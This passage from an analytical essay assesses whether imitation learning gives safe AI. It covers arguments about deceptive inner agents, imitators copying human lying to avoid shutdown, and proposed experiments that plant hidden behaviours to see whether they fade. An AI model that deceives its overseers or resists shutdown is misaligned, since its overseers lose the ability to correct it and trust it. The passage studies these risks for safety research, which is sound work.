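The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, because a tyrant who seized power would usually still want subjects. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion could therefore be right about extinction even if a faithful imitator of an ambitious person were very dangerous in other ways.

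Matthew himself expected imitators to be safe because they would not become extremely powerful. He considered this an unsound basis for safety in the long run, since almost any system is safe if it is weak enough. An imitator's abilities might also exceed one person's. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* points out that developers could run a faithful simulation of a person faster as technology improves, which would in effect give them a superhuman researcher. The post presents this as an advantage, but acknowledges that someone would still have to work out how the simulation could improve itself safely.

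Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the silent teacher paper with Cohen and Hutter, argued in 2025 that a system that imitates people will also copy their drive for self-preservation and their deceit. Unlike most of the six arguments, this one does not require a hidden agent or a training failure. If 1% of people would lie to avoid being shut down, a perfect imitator of a randomly chosen person would lie in 1% of such situations, or about 10,000 times in a million.

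Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests the reply that people have always lied and tried to stay alive without causing human extinction. But this reply also assumes that the imitator has no more power than people have had. Choosing honest demonstrators would help, although a model trained on internet text learns from everyone who wrote it. Sampling at a low temperature would remove only the lies that few people would tell. The meaning of faithful imitation is also unclear here, because no human demonstrator has ever faced being switched off and restarted.

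### What experiments could settle

Krueger's concern is the easiest to test. Researchers could train an imitator on a program that plans only three moves ahead, then place it in positions where looking further ahead leads to a different choice. They could also test versions of the network saved during training to see whether it ever goes through a phase of unlimited planning. The chess experiments already provide some evidence against the idea that imitation readily recovers an unlimited planner, at least in small models of one game. Where these models surpassed their demonstrators, the gain seemed to come from removing occasional blunders, and their play stayed far below what the best planning achieves.

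How a deceptive agent would arise in Hubinger's scenario is a separate question from whether it would last. Researchers could study the second question by planting a hidden behaviour in a network, continuing ordinary imitation training on data that never triggers it, and measuring how quickly it fades. Repeating this with different network designs would test Cohen and Hutter's claim about unused parts. These experiments would not show whether training produces a deceptive agent on its own.

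Emergent misalignment provides only indirect evidence on both questions. It has appeared in base models, so it does not seem to require earlier reward training. But the training examples were openly bad, and the resulting behaviour was easy to see and, in one model, easy to reverse. We can therefore infer little from it about an agent that already behaves well during training.

Researchers could test Bengio's concern on a small scale by giving people and base models the same chances to lie for money and comparing how often each lies. Chat models are less suitable because their reward training may have made them either more or less honest than the people they learned from. Current methods of simulating individuals probably could not predict how a particular person would respond to temptation, since Park and colleagues' simulations predicted choices in economic games poorly.

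No experiment of this kind can settle Christiano's argument, because the competing programs agree on all the evidence until the planned mistake. A mathematical comparison of their lengths might settle it, though the answer could depend on the programming language. The objection about power is even harder to test. Researchers can observe people who manage a company or win an election, but rivals and laws constrain those people, and an imitator trained on their decisions would learn how they behave under those constraints.
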